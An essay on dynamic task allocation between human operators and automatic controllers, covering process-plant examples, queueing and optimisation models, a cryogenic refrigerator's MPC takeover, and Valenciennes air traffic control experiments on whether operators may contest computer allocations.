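# When a computer assigns the work: may the human operator contest its commands?

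## The human's place below an allocating computer

Dynamic task allocation is the division of work between a human and an automatic system while the work is going on. In a chemical plant, for example, temperatures, pressures and liquid levels must stay near set values. An operator can look after some of these variables and an automatic controller the others, and the split can change from minute to minute as the operator gets more or less busy. The task allocator, which can be a person or a computer, decides on the split.

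When a computer allocates the work, the operator does the share it assigns and an automatic controller does the rest. But when a tank overflows, managers and investigators usually want the operator to explain what happened in the whole plant. So it matters what the operator may do about a computer decision that looks wrong. To contest a decision is to refuse it, question it or try to change it, whether or not the attempt works. Overriding goes further, because the human's command immediately replaces the computer's. A veto blocks something the computer has proposed before it takes effect.

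Designers can give the human one of two roles. A partial decision-maker decides only about the tasks the allocator assigns them. A global supervisor watches the whole process and may overrule the computer anywhere in it. Which role is better depends on how reliable the human and the computer are and on how much spare time the human has.

### Vertical and horizontal cooperation

Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from control engineers at the University of Valenciennes in France. In *Cooperation between Humans and Machines*, Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues (1996) distinguish vertical from horizontal cooperation and credit the distinction to Patrick Millot's work in 1988, the year he published *Supervision des procédés automatisés et ergonomie*.

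In vertical cooperation the operator is responsible for every variable of the process and can ask a decision-support tool for advice. The tool can guide the operator towards finding a solution unaided, which maintains the operator's knowledge of the process but takes too long in an emergency. It can also propose a finished solution when stress or time pressure would stop the operator from finding one. The operator may reject the proposal, so Lemoine and colleagues want the tool to display its reasoning, which would let the operator check quickly whether the tool or the operator is wrong. In both cases the computer only advises and the human issues the commands to the plant, so the operator has no computer commands to override.

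Horizontal cooperation connects the tool's output directly to the control system of the process. The human and the automatic controller work side by side, each on its own tasks, to relieve the human when there is too much to do. Millot and Vanderhaegen, in *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems*, trace both structures to a 1989 paper by Millot, Taborin and Kamoun, and they place the task allocator on a level above the two workers. The human therefore works beside the automatic controller but below the allocator.

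In explicit allocation, the human operator decides whether a person or the computer does each task. The operator judges their own workload and the state of the process, and hands tasks to the machine when overloaded. This is fairly easy to build, but allocating tasks adds to the operator's work when they have the least time for it. In implicit allocation, the computer assigns the tasks. This relieves the operator of that work, but the designer must solve the harder problem of specifying a criterion for assigning them.

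Greenstein and Revesman proposed in 1986 that the computer predict what the operator will do next and give the machine the remaining tasks. Lemoine and colleagues found the idea enticing but hardly feasible at the time, because attempts to model human decisions had run into many difficulties. The Valenciennes group's allocator instead searches for the split of tasks that gives the best performance of the whole process, while keeping the operator's load between a minimum and a maximum to avoid both underload and overload.

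An allocation is pre-emptive if it can still change after it is made, and non-pre-emptive if it cannot. This distinction is separate from the one between explicit and implicit allocation, but the two are easy to confuse because the Valenciennes air traffic experiments paired explicit allocation with pre-emptive and implicit with non-pre-emptive. Controllers in the implicit condition had no say in the allocation and could not change it afterwards. Other combinations are possible. A designer could have the computer allocate the work and then either let the human revise the result or let only the computer revise it. Both designs are implicit and pre-emptive, but only the first lets the operator change the computer's allocation.

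As Millot and Vanderhaegen describe the implicit condition, the support system that solved some of the air traffic conflicts also controlled the allocator, so the human's supposed equal was part of the machine that assigned the work.

### A plant with six control loops

Suppose a plant has six control loops, each with a sensor, a valve or heater, and a controller that compares the sensor's reading with a set value and adjusts the valve or heater. Controlling one loop takes 15% of an operator's time. The computer that allocates the loops must keep the operator's load between 30% and 60%, so it can assign the operator two, three or four loops. It assigns three, a load of 45%, and gives the other three to the automatic controller.

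Suppose a tank's level gauge in one of the automatic controller's loops starts to drift, reading a little lower every hour. The controller responds to the falling reading by letting in more liquid, which brings the reading back to its set value while the real level climbs. The loop looks healthy in the computer's data. But the operator has other information, perhaps from an inlet pump that has been running longer than it should or a colleague who has walked past the tank.

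An operator who is a partial decision-maker must leave the control loop alone. They can contest the allocation in a weak sense, by reporting the problem, if there is anyone to report it to. The loop stays with the automatic controller until the allocator reassigns it, and nothing triggers a reassignment because the reading is on target.

A global supervisor takes over the loop and shuts the inlet valve. That makes four loops and a load of 60%, the permitted maximum. The tank is safe, but a second fault in another of the controller's loops would push the load to 75%.

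If the human operator can revise the allocation, they can solve this by taking the faulty loop and handing a healthy one to the automatic controller. This swap brings the load back to 45%, but the operator now has to manage the allocation, a chore that implicit allocation was meant to remove. If the computer can also revise the allocation, it may take the drifting loop back, since nothing in its data marks that loop as unsuitable.

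The arithmetic so far is too favorable to the global supervisor because it leaves out the time spent watching. Somebody has to watch the controller's three loops to find the fault. Suppose that watching a loop takes 5% of the operator's time, a third of what controlling it takes.

| Situation | Loops the operator controls | Load from control alone | Load with watching included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
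| The computer's original assignment | 3 | 45% | 60% |
| After taking over the drifting loop | 4 | 60% | 70% |
| After taking over a second faulty loop | 5 | 75% | 80% |

A supervisor who controls *h* of the six loops and watches the rest carries a load of 15*h* + 5(6 − *h*), or 30 + 10*h* percent. The maximum load is 60%, so *h* cannot exceed three. The original assignment already reaches this limit, so even one takeover would exceed it. The allocator would have to assign only two loops to leave room for one takeover, and only one loop to leave room for two.

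The 5% is invented, but the consequence holds for any figure above zero. An allocator that counts only the loops it has assigned will give a global supervisor as much work as a partial decision-maker. The designer has to settle the human's role before writing the allocation rule, because the role determines how much time the rule must keep in reserve.

### Answerable for the allocator's mistakes

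The computer made two mistakes in this example. The automatic controller overfilled the tank, and the allocator left the loop with a controller that could not run it properly. The operator made neither mistake, but if they are answerable for the plant, they are answerable for both. The allocating computer therefore creates a paradox, because the operator is subordinate to the allocator and also responsible for its errors.

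The word "paradox" is used fairly strictly here. Bainbridge (1983) distinguishes it from irony in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on how automating a process can enlarge the problems with its human operator. An irony is a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect, while a paradox seems absurd but may be sound. Letting a computer divide the work may well be sound, if it does so better than a busy human would, and so may keeping a human answerable for the plant. Doing both at once causes trouble, which is worst in abnormal conditions. Bainbridge notes that the classic approach to automation leaves the operator responsible for those conditions.

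Millot, Vanderhaegen and Debernard (2017), in *Authority and Cooperation between Humans and Machines*, approach the same tension from the design side. They hold that operators must master the process and the situation they manage despite the automation, and must remain active in the control and supervisory loop. An operator with three loops out of six is active, but it is less clear whether they can master a process when half of it is off limits to them.

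### Ability, authority and responsibility

It helps to separate ability, authority and responsibility, which ordinary talk of being "in charge" mixes together. Ability is having the skill, information and time to do something. Authority is the power, built into the system or granted by rule, to make a decision take effect. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. A common rule of thumb in human-factors engineering is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.

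The six-loop plant breaks this rule in several places. The automatic controller has authority over the drifting loop but can't control it with a bad gauge. The partial decision-maker has the ability to fix the loop but not the authority, and may still get the blame. Human-factors researchers call this second mismatch the responsibility-authority double bind. The global supervisor has authority over all six loops but only has time for perhaps four.

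The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc and Serge Debernard, one of the Valenciennes engineers, argue that a machine can hold authority but not responsibility. It has authority if it is connected to the valve and the rules let its command through. To be responsible, an agent must be able to owe something to other people and to give an account when it fails to deliver. A level controller has no duty to neglect, punishing it would change nothing, and an inquiry can only read its logs.

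Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019) use the word differently. In *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions*, they mark who holds the authority and the responsibility at each step of a well-known ten-step scale of automation. On the top four steps, where the computer acts without asking, they assign all the responsibility to the computer. One step below, the computer announces an action and gives the human a limited time to veto it. They assign responsibility to the computer if the human lets the action pass, and to the human if the human vetoes it.

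This contradicts Hoc and Debernard much less than it seems to, because Bouzekri and colleagues assign responsibility in order to identify the actor at the root of an unwanted outcome. A machine can be that actor, as the level controller is in the example. They also write that the designer of an automated system, as well as its operator, may be responsible for what it does. So, for purposes of blame or compensation, the responsibility that their table gives to "the computer" falls on people who are not in the control room. Hoc and Debernard seem right about answerability, so relieving the operator of responsibility for three loops means naming somebody else to take it on.

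Bouzekri and colleagues also found that authority does not shift steadily from human to computer up the scale. The computer has all of it on the seventh step. The human gets a little back on the eighth, the right to ask for information, but loses it on the ninth. A system's level of automation is therefore not enough to determine what its human operator may contest.

### The case for a global supervisor

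*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives the most direct recent statement of this case. It sets out fourteen design rules for systems in which people and machines share a task. The sixth is that users must be able to take full control of the automation at any time, whatever it has decided, because people are always responsible for what the system does, even while the automation is in control.

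Another of their rules supplies an argument based on ability. Automation cannot reliably detect when its model of the world is wrong, so someone else must be able to see the error. A drifting gauge causes this kind of error. The controller computes correctly from a false reading, so even a careful computation will not reveal the fault. Only an observer with other information can find it, and finding it does little good if the observer may not act. Jalaeian and colleagues would have the display show users how the automation's model differs from the world even when the automation has detected no problem.

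The law has sometimes taken the same view. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires that drivers be able at all times to control their vehicles or guide their animals (quoted in Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*).

Jalaeian and colleagues distilled their 2025 rules from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from eight practitioners and then from another thirteen, who tried the rules on real technologies. This is decent evidence that designers can understand and apply the rules, but it isn't evidence that plants or aircraft do better when humans can override everything. Jalaeian and colleagues call for empirical tests.

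The argument "Users are responsible, so they must have control" also assumes that the responsibility is fixed. If operators have more responsibility than authority, a designer can correct the mismatch by giving them more authority, but an employer or a legislator can correct it equally well by giving them less responsibility. In many workplaces the responsibility probably is fixed, at least for now, and there the argument holds.

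Jalaeian and colleagues say that the right to override is not enough by itself. In their next rule, they warn that people overloaded with other tasks will be held responsible for automated actions they cannot possibly control, and they ask for both the ability and the time to intervene. The supervisor in the last row of the table, at 80%, is such a person. Speed can have the same effect as overload. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, to which large numbers of trading programs contributed, acting faster and on a larger scale than any human could. Even a person with full authority over those programs could not have intervened in time.

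### The case for a partial decision-maker

Attention is limited, so a person with a smaller area to look after can look after it properly. The partial decision-maker in the example spends 45% of their time on three loops and none on the other three. Because operators sometimes make mistakes under load, this division makes the loops they control safer.

Clear boundaries also help keep two controllers from working against each other on the same variable. If the operator closes the inlet valve because the tank is too full, while the automatic controller opens it because the gauge reads low, the tank gets a mixture of both commands that nobody intended. Lemoine and colleagues had their allocator inform the human and the machine of every allocation to prevent such conflicts. If the operator may override the computer anywhere, the risk returns unless each takeover also disconnects the automatic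 controller and everyone involved knows it has.

The boundary also prevents the operator, as a partial decision-maker, from overriding a controller that was right. Without it, an operator who distrusts the computer may take over a healthy loop because its behaviour looks strange, and run it worse than the computer would have.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, object on related grounds to the usual principle of human-centred automation, that the human must have final authority. They say that whether this principle is correct depends on the context, and they use probability theory to defend letting the machine start a transfer of authority in some cases. The Valenciennes air traffic experiments also gave their best results when controllers could not change the allocation. However, the computer also made the allocation in that condition,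 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that restriction.

The partial role is weakest when the gauge drifts. A division of labour works as long as each side can detect the faults in its own area, but in this example only the other side can see the fault. A rule that lets the operator raise an alarm about any loop, without taking it over, would partly offset this weakness, but only if someone with authority over the allocator is listening and can act before the tank is full.

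Fairness also requires an employer who wants partial decision-makers to limit their responsibility to the tasks they are assigned, and to put in writing who is responsible for the other tasks and for the allocation. Otherwise, an inquiry will treat the operator as a global supervisor, even though they worked the shift as a partial decision-maker.

Where the employer does meet that condition, the choice between the roles depends largely on how often overrides would help and how often they would do harm. An override helps when the computer is wrong and the human would do better, and it does harm when the computer is right. These frequencies depend on how often the computer errs, how many of its errors the human catches, and how many of its correct commands the human rejects by mistake. Researchers can estimate these quantities from laboratory experiments with operators and unreliable computers.

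## A process plant whose computer divides the control variables

A computer can use several rules to divide a plant's control variables between an operator and an automatic controller. The rule matters to an operator who disagrees with the computer because it determines which facts can change the allocation. For example, a rule that depends only on how busy the operator is takes no account of the operator's belief that the automatic controller is making mistakes.

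### A queue with two servers

In the 1970s William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, described this kind of work as a queue. Events that need attention, such as a failing pump or a rising temperature, arrive at random like customers in a shop, and both the human and the computer serve them. In *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*, Rouse (1975) applied the idea to detecting and correcting failures, and considered both a fixed division of responsibility and one that changes during the work. A year later, in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, Rouse, Chu and colleagues described the human and the computer as very different servers, both imperfect, that could communicate only imperfectly.

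Rouse's simulations used the number of tasks, the difference in speed between human and computer, and the probabilities of several types of computer error to predict the average delay in performing a task and the percentage of decisions the computer would make. *Human-Computer Interaction in Multitask Situations* (Rouse, 1977) also varied how often events arrived, how often the human made errors, and how much feedback the human and the computer had about each other.

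An example with invented numbers shows how computer errors cause delay. Suppose 20 events an hour arrive at random and an operator can handle 30 an hour. The standard formula for a single server, one divided by the difference between the two rates, gives an average of 6 minutes from an event's arrival to its completion. If a computer takes half of the events, the operator's average falls to 3 minutes. If the computer gets three in ten of its events wrong and these return to the operator, the operator handles 13 an hour and the average rises to about 3.5 minutes.

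So even a computer with a 30% error rate can save the operator time, provided somebody notices the errors. Errors that nobody notices add nothing to the delay, so a designer who considered only delay would prefer a computer whose errors went unnoticed.

Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, suggest using the computer as a backup that takes on responsibility when the human's workload becomes excessive and gives it up when the workload is acceptable again. A threshold determines when to turn the computer on.

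The 1976 report reviews queueing theory that could apply to such a design. For a single server that costs something to run and to switch on or off, the best rule often has two thresholds. The server starts when more than *M* customers are waiting and stops when *m* or fewer remain, and the gap between the thresholds prevents constant switching. With two classes of customer, the server can start when a weighted sum of their numbers, *an*₁ + *bn*₂, exceeds a limit *c*. In a plant, this would let one urgent alarm count as much as several routine ones.

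With workload thresholds, the longer an operator who distrusts the computer spends checking its work, the longer the queue gets and the more work the computer takes on.

In Rouse's model the responsibilities of human and computer overlap, so the two may conflict by acting on the same task. Rouse and colleagues report that, in simulations, giving each side more feedback about the other's actions and plans reduced these conflicts and improved overall performance. A simple status indicator can show the human what the computer is doing. Keeping the computer informed about the human is harder, because a human who has to report every plan may spend more time reporting than working. Rouse and colleagues concluded that the computer needs a model of how the human detects events and chooses between tasks.

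They also planned to study whether pilots would notice when a computer aid's performance declined. An operator has to be able to notice such a decline to have a reason to contest the computer's commands.

### Predicting the operator's next task

Joel Greenstein, who worked on such a model in Rouse's group, later tested the idea with Mark Revesman. In *Two Simulation Studies Investigating Means of Human-Computer Communication for Dynamic Task Allocation* (1986), they simulated two ways of getting the human's plans into the computer. In explicit communication, the human enters the plans. In implicit communication (distinct from implicit allocation), the computer predicts them from a model of the human's strategy and leaves the predicted task to the human.

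The value of implicit communication depends on how accurately the computer predicts the human's choice. Suppose four tasks are waiting, and the human and the computer each start on one at the same moment. If the computer picks at random, it picks the human's task one time in four. Now suppose it has a model that predicts the human's choice correctly half the time, and it picks at random among the other three tasks. The two collide only if the prediction is wrong, which happens half the time, and the computer then picks the human's task, which happens one time in three, so they collide one time in six. With a model that is right 80% of the time, they collide one time in fifteen.

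In this example even a mediocre model is useful, because the computer only has to avoid the human's task more often than it would by chance. In Greenstein and Revesman's simulations, a model with only modest predictive validity could likewise improve the system's performance. This weakens the later objection by Lemoine and colleagues that human decisions are too hard to model, since an allocator may not need a very good model.

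But Greenstein and Revesman also found that the value of the prediction depends on how the computer uses it. Suppose the computer always takes the most urgent of the three remaining tasks, and a human who departs from the prediction chooses the same one. If the model is right 50% of the time, they collide half the time, twice as often as with no model. The model would have to be right more than 75% of the time to do better than random picking.

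A real operator may also be least predictable when something unusual happens. If the operator leaves a routine task to look at a suspicious tank, the allocator records a wrong prediction but cannot distinguish an objection from a change of habit. An operator who wants to contest an allocation therefore needs explicit communication, such as a button for claiming a task, even if the computer predicts the routine choices. Greenstein and Revesman found that the value of explicit communication depends on how much time it takes the human, so the button should be quick to use.

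### Searching for the best split

The Valenciennes group's allocator is an optimiser that Millot and Kamoun published in 1988. The operator handles *h* of the plant's *n* variables, and the controller handles the other *n* − *h*. The allocator searches for the *h* that maximises the plant's performance *J*(*h*) while keeping the operator's workload *L*(*h*) between a minimum and a maximum.

Lemoine and colleagues describe an optimiser that changes the number of variables on each side, checks the performance of the whole process, and repeats this until it reaches the best performance. The workload limits rule out some splits, however well the plant would run under them. In the six-loop plant, they leave only three to compare.

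If the automatic controller could run every variable better than the operator, optimizing for performance alone would leave the operator with nothing to do. The lower limit prevents this, so the plant gives up some performance to avoid underloading the operator.

Researchers at Valenciennes tested the optimiser in the laboratory on a simulated process that runs continuously rather than in batches. They added disturbances, and the operator and the automatic controller shared the work of correcting the resulting errors. Lemoine and colleagues report that the process performed nearly as well as it could and that the operator's workload stayed well regulated, which they attribute to the implicit allocation. Their summary is reasonable evidence that the method works, but it doesn't reliably show how well, because it gives no figures and Millot is a co-author. It also mentions no comparison with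 operators who were free to change the allocation.

The disturbances were also faults in the process, which the optimiser is meant to handle, rather than faults in the optimiser's own information. The method relies on a correct measurement of performance and a correct estimate of workload, but the problem as stated above does not account for the chance that either is wrong.

In the six-loop plant, for example, the level gauge drifts, so measured performance is excellent while the automatic controller overfills the tank. An operator who takes control of the tank and lowers the liquid to its proper level moves the reading away from the set value, which worsens measured performance even though the plant is now safer. The optimiser would then score the split that gave the operator the tank lower, and could respond by assigning the operator fewer variables.

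The calculation does not include the operator's objections separately, so an objection can affect the allocation only through its effect on performance or workload. An operator could perhaps get rid of an unwanted variable by controlling it badly, but that would be a poor way to object.

Later allocators were designed to allow more for the computer's errors. *A quantitative model for adaptive task allocation in human-computer interfaces* (Rencken and Durrant-Whyte, 1993) describes one that continually measures the speed and error rate of both the human and the computer. This is an improvement where the system can recognise an error soon after it happens, but it would not help with the drifting gauge, because the computer cannot detect the drift.

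### Taking over part of a refrigerator

A designer can also build the operator's objection into the calculation as a value that the computer must accept. *Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator* (Alamir, Bonnay and colleagues, 2017) explains how to do this for an experimental plant in Grenoble that uses liquid helium to cool superconducting circuits.

The plant's controllers use model predictive control (MPC). Every 5 seconds, each controller uses a mathematical model to predict what different sequences of control moves would do over the next 8 minutes or so. It chooses the sequence that minimizes a combined measure of how far the plant strays from where it should be and how much control effort it uses. It then makes only the first move and repeats the calculation with new measurements. The arrangement is hierarchical because a coordinating program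 sends two local controllers their set-points, the values they should aim for.

One local controller uses a valve and a heater to regulate the level of the helium bath and the temperature at the valve's inlet. The other uses a valve at a turbine's inlet to keep the gas leaving the turbine warm enough that droplets don't form and break the turbine. The coordinator is a higher-level computer that issues commands, and the operator can replace some of them. It doesn't divide variables between a human and a machine, whereas Millot and Kamoun's optimiser does.

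The two halves of the plant disturb each other through pressures, temperatures and flow rates, which Alamir and colleagues call coupling signals. If each local controller ignores them, they can destabilise the plant. The coordinator therefore goes through the following steps before it sends out set-points:

1. It picks trial set-points *r* and guesses how the coupling signals *v* will develop over the next 8 minutes.
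2. Each local controller works out its best moves for that *r* and *v*. It sends back the coupling signals its moves would cause, *v̂*, and its share of the cost for the whole plant.
3. The coordinator mixes the two sets of signals, so that the new *v* is (1 − β)*v* + β*v̂*, and sends the result out again. With β at 0.5, 400 rounds are generally enough for the signals to stop changing. This stable result is the "fixed point" of the paper's title.
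4. The coordinator repeats all this for 27 trial set-points and fits a quadratic function, *Ĵ*(*r*) = ½*r*ᵀ*Qr* + *f*ᵀ*r* + *c*, to the costs. The lowest point of this function, *r* = −*Q*⁻¹*f*, gives the set-points it finally sends.

In the simulations, the coordinator never needed more than 0.31 seconds to find the set-points.

In the milder form of takeover, the operator replaces one of the coordinator's set-points, for example *r*ⱼ, the value for the helium level. The coordinator then recomputes the other two set-points to minimise the same function, with *r*ⱼ fixed at the operator's value. Nothing else in the control system has to change. The rest of the plant adjusts to the operator's decision, whereas Millot and Kamoun's optimiser could work against it.

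Because the function is quadratic, the predicted extra cost grows with the square of the distance between the operator's value and the one the coordinator would have chosen. A designer could show the operator this cost before the takeover. It would be useful advice, but like any figure the coordinator computes, it would be misleading if the coordinator's information were wrong. The display should also warn of dangerous values, because the formula has no limits to rule out a set-point that would make the turbine too cold. Alamir and colleagues leave limits on the plant's variables for later work.

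Seizing an actuator, a device such as a valve or heater that acts directly on the plant, is more drastic. If the operator takes over the helium valve, *u*₁₁, the local controller can control only the heater. The valve's position becomes an outside influence on that half of the plant, so the coupling signal *v*₁, which used to contain only the effects of the other half, *v*₁₂, now also contains *u*₁₁. Alamir and colleagues treat the operator as a third subsystem, alongside the two automatic ones.

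This can stop the rounds in step 3 from settling. They settle only if the matrix *Z*(β) = (1 − β)*I* + β*M* has a spectral radius below 1. Here *I* is the identity matrix, *M* describes how each half of the plant responds to the other's signals, and the spectral radius is, roughly, the factor by which an error shrinks or grows from one round to the next. Without the valve, the local controller responds differently, so *M* changes and a β of 0.5 may no longer work. If the rounds don't settle, the coordinator has no valid cost to minimise. Alamir and colleagues warn that some takeovers may threaten the plant's stability or require new settings for the local controllers. Engineers have to assess each takeover as a new control structure.

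A human subsystem also poses a difficulty because the automatic controllers send predictions of their own behaviour for the next 8 minutes and the operator does not. The coordinator could assume that the valve will stay where the operator leaves it, or it could use a model of the operator, which raises Greenstein and Revesman's problem again.

The amount of testing also grows rapidly with the number of actuators. If either the operator or the automation can control each of three actuators, there are seven possible combinations in which the operator controls at least one. With twenty actuators, there are more than a million. If a global supervisor may take over any actuator at any time, engineers can test only a small part of what that permission allows. Alamir and colleagues refer to predefined handover modes, and a plant with many actuators would probably have to restrict the operator to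 modes that have been tested.

Their simulations cover heat disturbances and set-point changes in a simplified model of the plant. They use the equations to argue for both kinds of takeover, but simulate neither.

### When the controller fails

Operators most need to take over when the automation has broken down. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) require that operators of power grids, railways and air traffic management be able to do so. They describe three ways to share the work: a human carries out every action with advice from an AI system, both act, or the AI system runs simple functions on its own while the human decides how to combine them. If a fault occurs in the third, most automated arrangement, the system must be able to fall back to lower levels of automation, where the human can intervene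 in the finest detail.

For the refrigerator, the finest detail would mean the valves and the heater. The requirement therefore means that the operator must take over actuators, which changes the control structure, whereas changing a set-point would not. The operator must do this during a fault, and ideally will never have needed to intervene in those functions before. This is close to the irony Bainbridge described in 1983, and it suggests that engineers should test the fallback structures, and operators should practise using them, before the plant relies on them.

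Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply their framework to GridOptions, a tool that an electricity transmission operator already uses in a control room. The tool offers staff several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and the staff carry out the one they choose. The researchers want it shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before it is used in a more automated arrangement. Because staff are still in control, its use so far provides no evidence of how well people take over when an automatic controller fails.

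In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) propose a way to check a level of automation before anybody uses it. HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers jointly control physical equipment. Their example is a simulated car that follows another on a single-lane road. They derive a model with 13 states from a much more detailed computer simulation of a driver's perception and decisions. They then set up a game in which the automation plays against everything outside its control, including the driver, the car in front and errors in the sensor reading.

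A program searches the game for a strategy that keeps the following car from overtaking the car ahead, whatever the driver in the model does. In the strategy it found, the automation accepts the driver's chosen acceleration when there is no hazard, gives a hint when the risk is low, and brakes against the driver's wishes when the risk is critical. If no safe strategy exists, the designers can refine the model of the driver or change what the automation may do, typically by giving it more actions. Giving the automation more actions shifts authority from the human to the machine, but an operator needs the reverse when the machine is at fault.

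The guarantee covers only the driver in the simplified model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose checking each strategy against the detailed driver simulation and refining the simple model wherever the strategy fails, but they did not apply this refinement in the study. In two lines of their published sample of a simulation run, the car's acceleration differs from the driver's choice even though the automation should not be intervening. A delay between choosing an acceleration and applying it might explain the difference.

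Engineers could use the same kind of game to check an actuator takeover in a plant. They would treat the operator's valve movements as outside the automation's control and search for a strategy that keeps the plant safe with the remaining actuators. For a failed controller, they would need another game, in which the automation has lost some or all of its actions and the operator must keep the plant safe. This second game requires a good model of how people behave when they take over unexpectedly, and a 13-state model of a driver keeping a safe distance is far from adequate.

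## Air traffic control: three ways to share conflicts with a computer

Around 1990 the Valenciennes group moved its work on task allocation from process plants to air traffic control. A plant's variables are defined before anyone divides them between an operator and an automatic controller. In air traffic control, the tasks to be divided are conflicts, each involving two or more aircraft that will come too close together unless somebody acts. People can disagree about which aircraft belong to a conflict, and this caused much of the later trouble.

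Two controllers manage each sector of French airspace. The radar controller watches the traffic, talks to the pilots and resolves conflicts by changing an aircraft's heading or level. The planning controller looks further ahead, coordinates with neighbouring sectors and tries to keep the radar controller's workload manageable. When traffic grows, a control centre can split a sector in two, but Lemoine and colleagues argued that sectors could not shrink any further, because each split adds coordination work and makes conflicts harder to resolve. So the group wanted a computer to resolve some of the conflicts for the radar controller.

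Hoc and Debernard (2003), in *Conception de la répartition dynamique d'activités entre opérateur humain et machine*, name the three methods the group tested: explicit allocation, implicit allocation, and assisted explicit allocation, in which the computer decides but a controller can change the result.

### A conflict solver for quiet nights

All three methods used the same conflict solver, SAINTEX, a French acronym for an experimental automatic system for night traffic control. At night, traffic is light enough for an aircraft to cross a sector in a straight line from an entry beacon to an exit beacon. SAINTEX could not handle daytime flights, which have to follow routes through several beacons.

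SAINTEX extended the paths of the aircraft in or near the sector to find conflicts, and sorted these by type, such as head-on or crossing. It then checked which ones it could solve. Its first version could solve only conflicts between two aircraft in level flight, and only by turning one of them. For each of these conflicts, it calculated the turn and the latest time to order it. If the allocator assigned the conflict to SAINTEX, it sent the order to the aircraft at that time and later ordered it back to its original heading.

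Lemoine and colleagues call the conflicts that SAINTEX could solve "shareable", because either the controller or the computer could take them. All other conflicts stayed with the controller. So the more conflicts the computer took, the harder the controller's remaining ones were on average.

### SPECTRA V1: one controller and two modes

The group's first experimental platform, SPECTRA V1, simulated an imaginary sector with a single radar controller. The researchers chose traffic of 40 to 50 aircraft an hour, with about 20 conflicts, to overload one person.

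In explicit mode, the controller was initially responsible for all the aircraft. The screen showed shareable conflicts in a special colour, along with the turn that SAINTEX proposed and its deadline. Controllers who felt overloaded could hand a conflict to SAINTEX and take it back if they changed their minds. After the deadline, SAINTEX could no longer solve the conflict, so a controller who hesitated too long had to deal with it alone.

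In implicit mode, a program estimated the controller's load from the demands of the current tasks. While the estimate stayed below a limit, new conflicts went to the controller. Above the limit, the program gave SAINTEX the shareable conflict with the nearest deadline. The controller could see SAINTEX's solution on the screen but could not reject it or take the conflict back.

The computer could not revise the allocation either, even when the controller's workload changed. Suppose a controller with time to spare receives a shareable conflict and starts work on it. A three-aircraft conflict then appears, which only the controller can solve. The controller is now overloaded and should be able to hand the earlier conflict to SAINTEX, but the rules forbid it. Lemoine and colleagues concluded that the implicit mode did not regulate workload as well as it could.

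After two hours of training in explicit mode, nine qualified controllers each did one run without aid, one in explicit mode and one in implicit mode, with different traffic each time. After each run, they rated their workload with the Task Load Index (TLX), a standard questionnaire.

Eight of the nine controllers rated the unaided run as the most demanding. Of those eight, four reported less workload in implicit mode and four in explicit mode. This even split is surprising, because the main argument for letting the computer allocate is that it spares the human that work. For the four who reported less workload in explicit mode, the saving was either small or outweighed by something else, perhaps the effort of keeping track of decisions they had not made.

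The researchers also measured fuel use, as the ratio of actual to theoretical consumption, and safety, as the number of air-misses (aircraft passing too close to each other) per conflict. Both were worse without aid, and the implicit mode seemed the safest. Safety also improved with the share of conflicts that SAINTEX handled. This may be partly because a program that reliably solves easy conflicts leaves a human fewer chances to make a mistake.

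### Where the gain in reliability came from

Millot and Vanderhaegen give a more detailed measure, which separates detecting a conflict from handling it correctly. They divide the number of conflicts the controllers detected by the number allocated to them, and the number handled correctly by the number detected. Multiplying the two rates gives the controllers' reliability.

| Condition | Detection rate | Resolution rate | Reliability |
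| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without aid | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Explicit mode | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Implicit mode | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

For the explicit mode, for example, 0.97 × 0.88 = 0.85. The two rates in the top row multiply to 0.74, but the published figure is 0.73, probably because the rates were rounded.

Out of 100 conflicts, unaided controllers missed 11 and mishandled about 15. In explicit mode they missed 3 and mishandled about 12, and in implicit mode they missed 3 and mishandled about 5. The two aided modes differed only in how well controllers handled the conflicts they noticed. In explicit mode, controllers had to judge their own load, choose conflicts for SAINTEX and watch its deadlines, which left less time for their own conflicts. Lemoine and colleagues call this a double role because the radar controller was also doing the planning controller's work.

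The better detection may have little to do with sharing the work. In explicit mode, the screen highlighted shareable conflicts in colour, which made controllers less likely to miss them. A display with the same colours but no automatic solver might have produced much of the improvement, but the researchers did not test one.

The two accounts of the experiment also differ. Lemoine and colleagues describe nine qualified controllers and about 20 conflicts, while Millot and Vanderhaegen describe fifteen controllers, nine expert and six inexperienced, and 54 conflicts. The nine experts are probably the same nine people, with Lemoine and colleagues leaving out the other six. The 54 conflicts may be the total for the three runs, which would make 18 per run, close to the 20 in the other account. Neither account confirms either explanation, so it is unclear whether the workload ratings and the reliability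 figures come from the same group of people.

The order of the runs is a more serious problem. The controllers apparently all worked without aid first, then in explicit mode and then in implicit mode. The researchers changed the traffic between runs to avoid learning effects, but this only kept the controllers from remembering particular conflicts, not from getting better at using an unfamiliar simulator. Reliability rose from each run to the next, as it would with practice alone. Practice probably doesn't explain a drop in failures from 27% to 8% among professionals, but it could explain a good part of the difference between the explicit and implicit modes.

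### Why controllers disliked the mode that worked best

The controllers disliked the implicit mode because they could not change the allocation when SAINTEX's solution was not the best one. *Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes* (Lemoine Pacaux, 1998) describes a trade-off between trust and performance. When the controller allocated the conflicts, trust grew but performance suffered. This must mean performance was worse than in the implicit mode, since the explicit mode still did better than no aid. When the computer allocated the conflicts, performance improved, partly because the workload fell, but the controller depended on the computer's choices and did not trust it.

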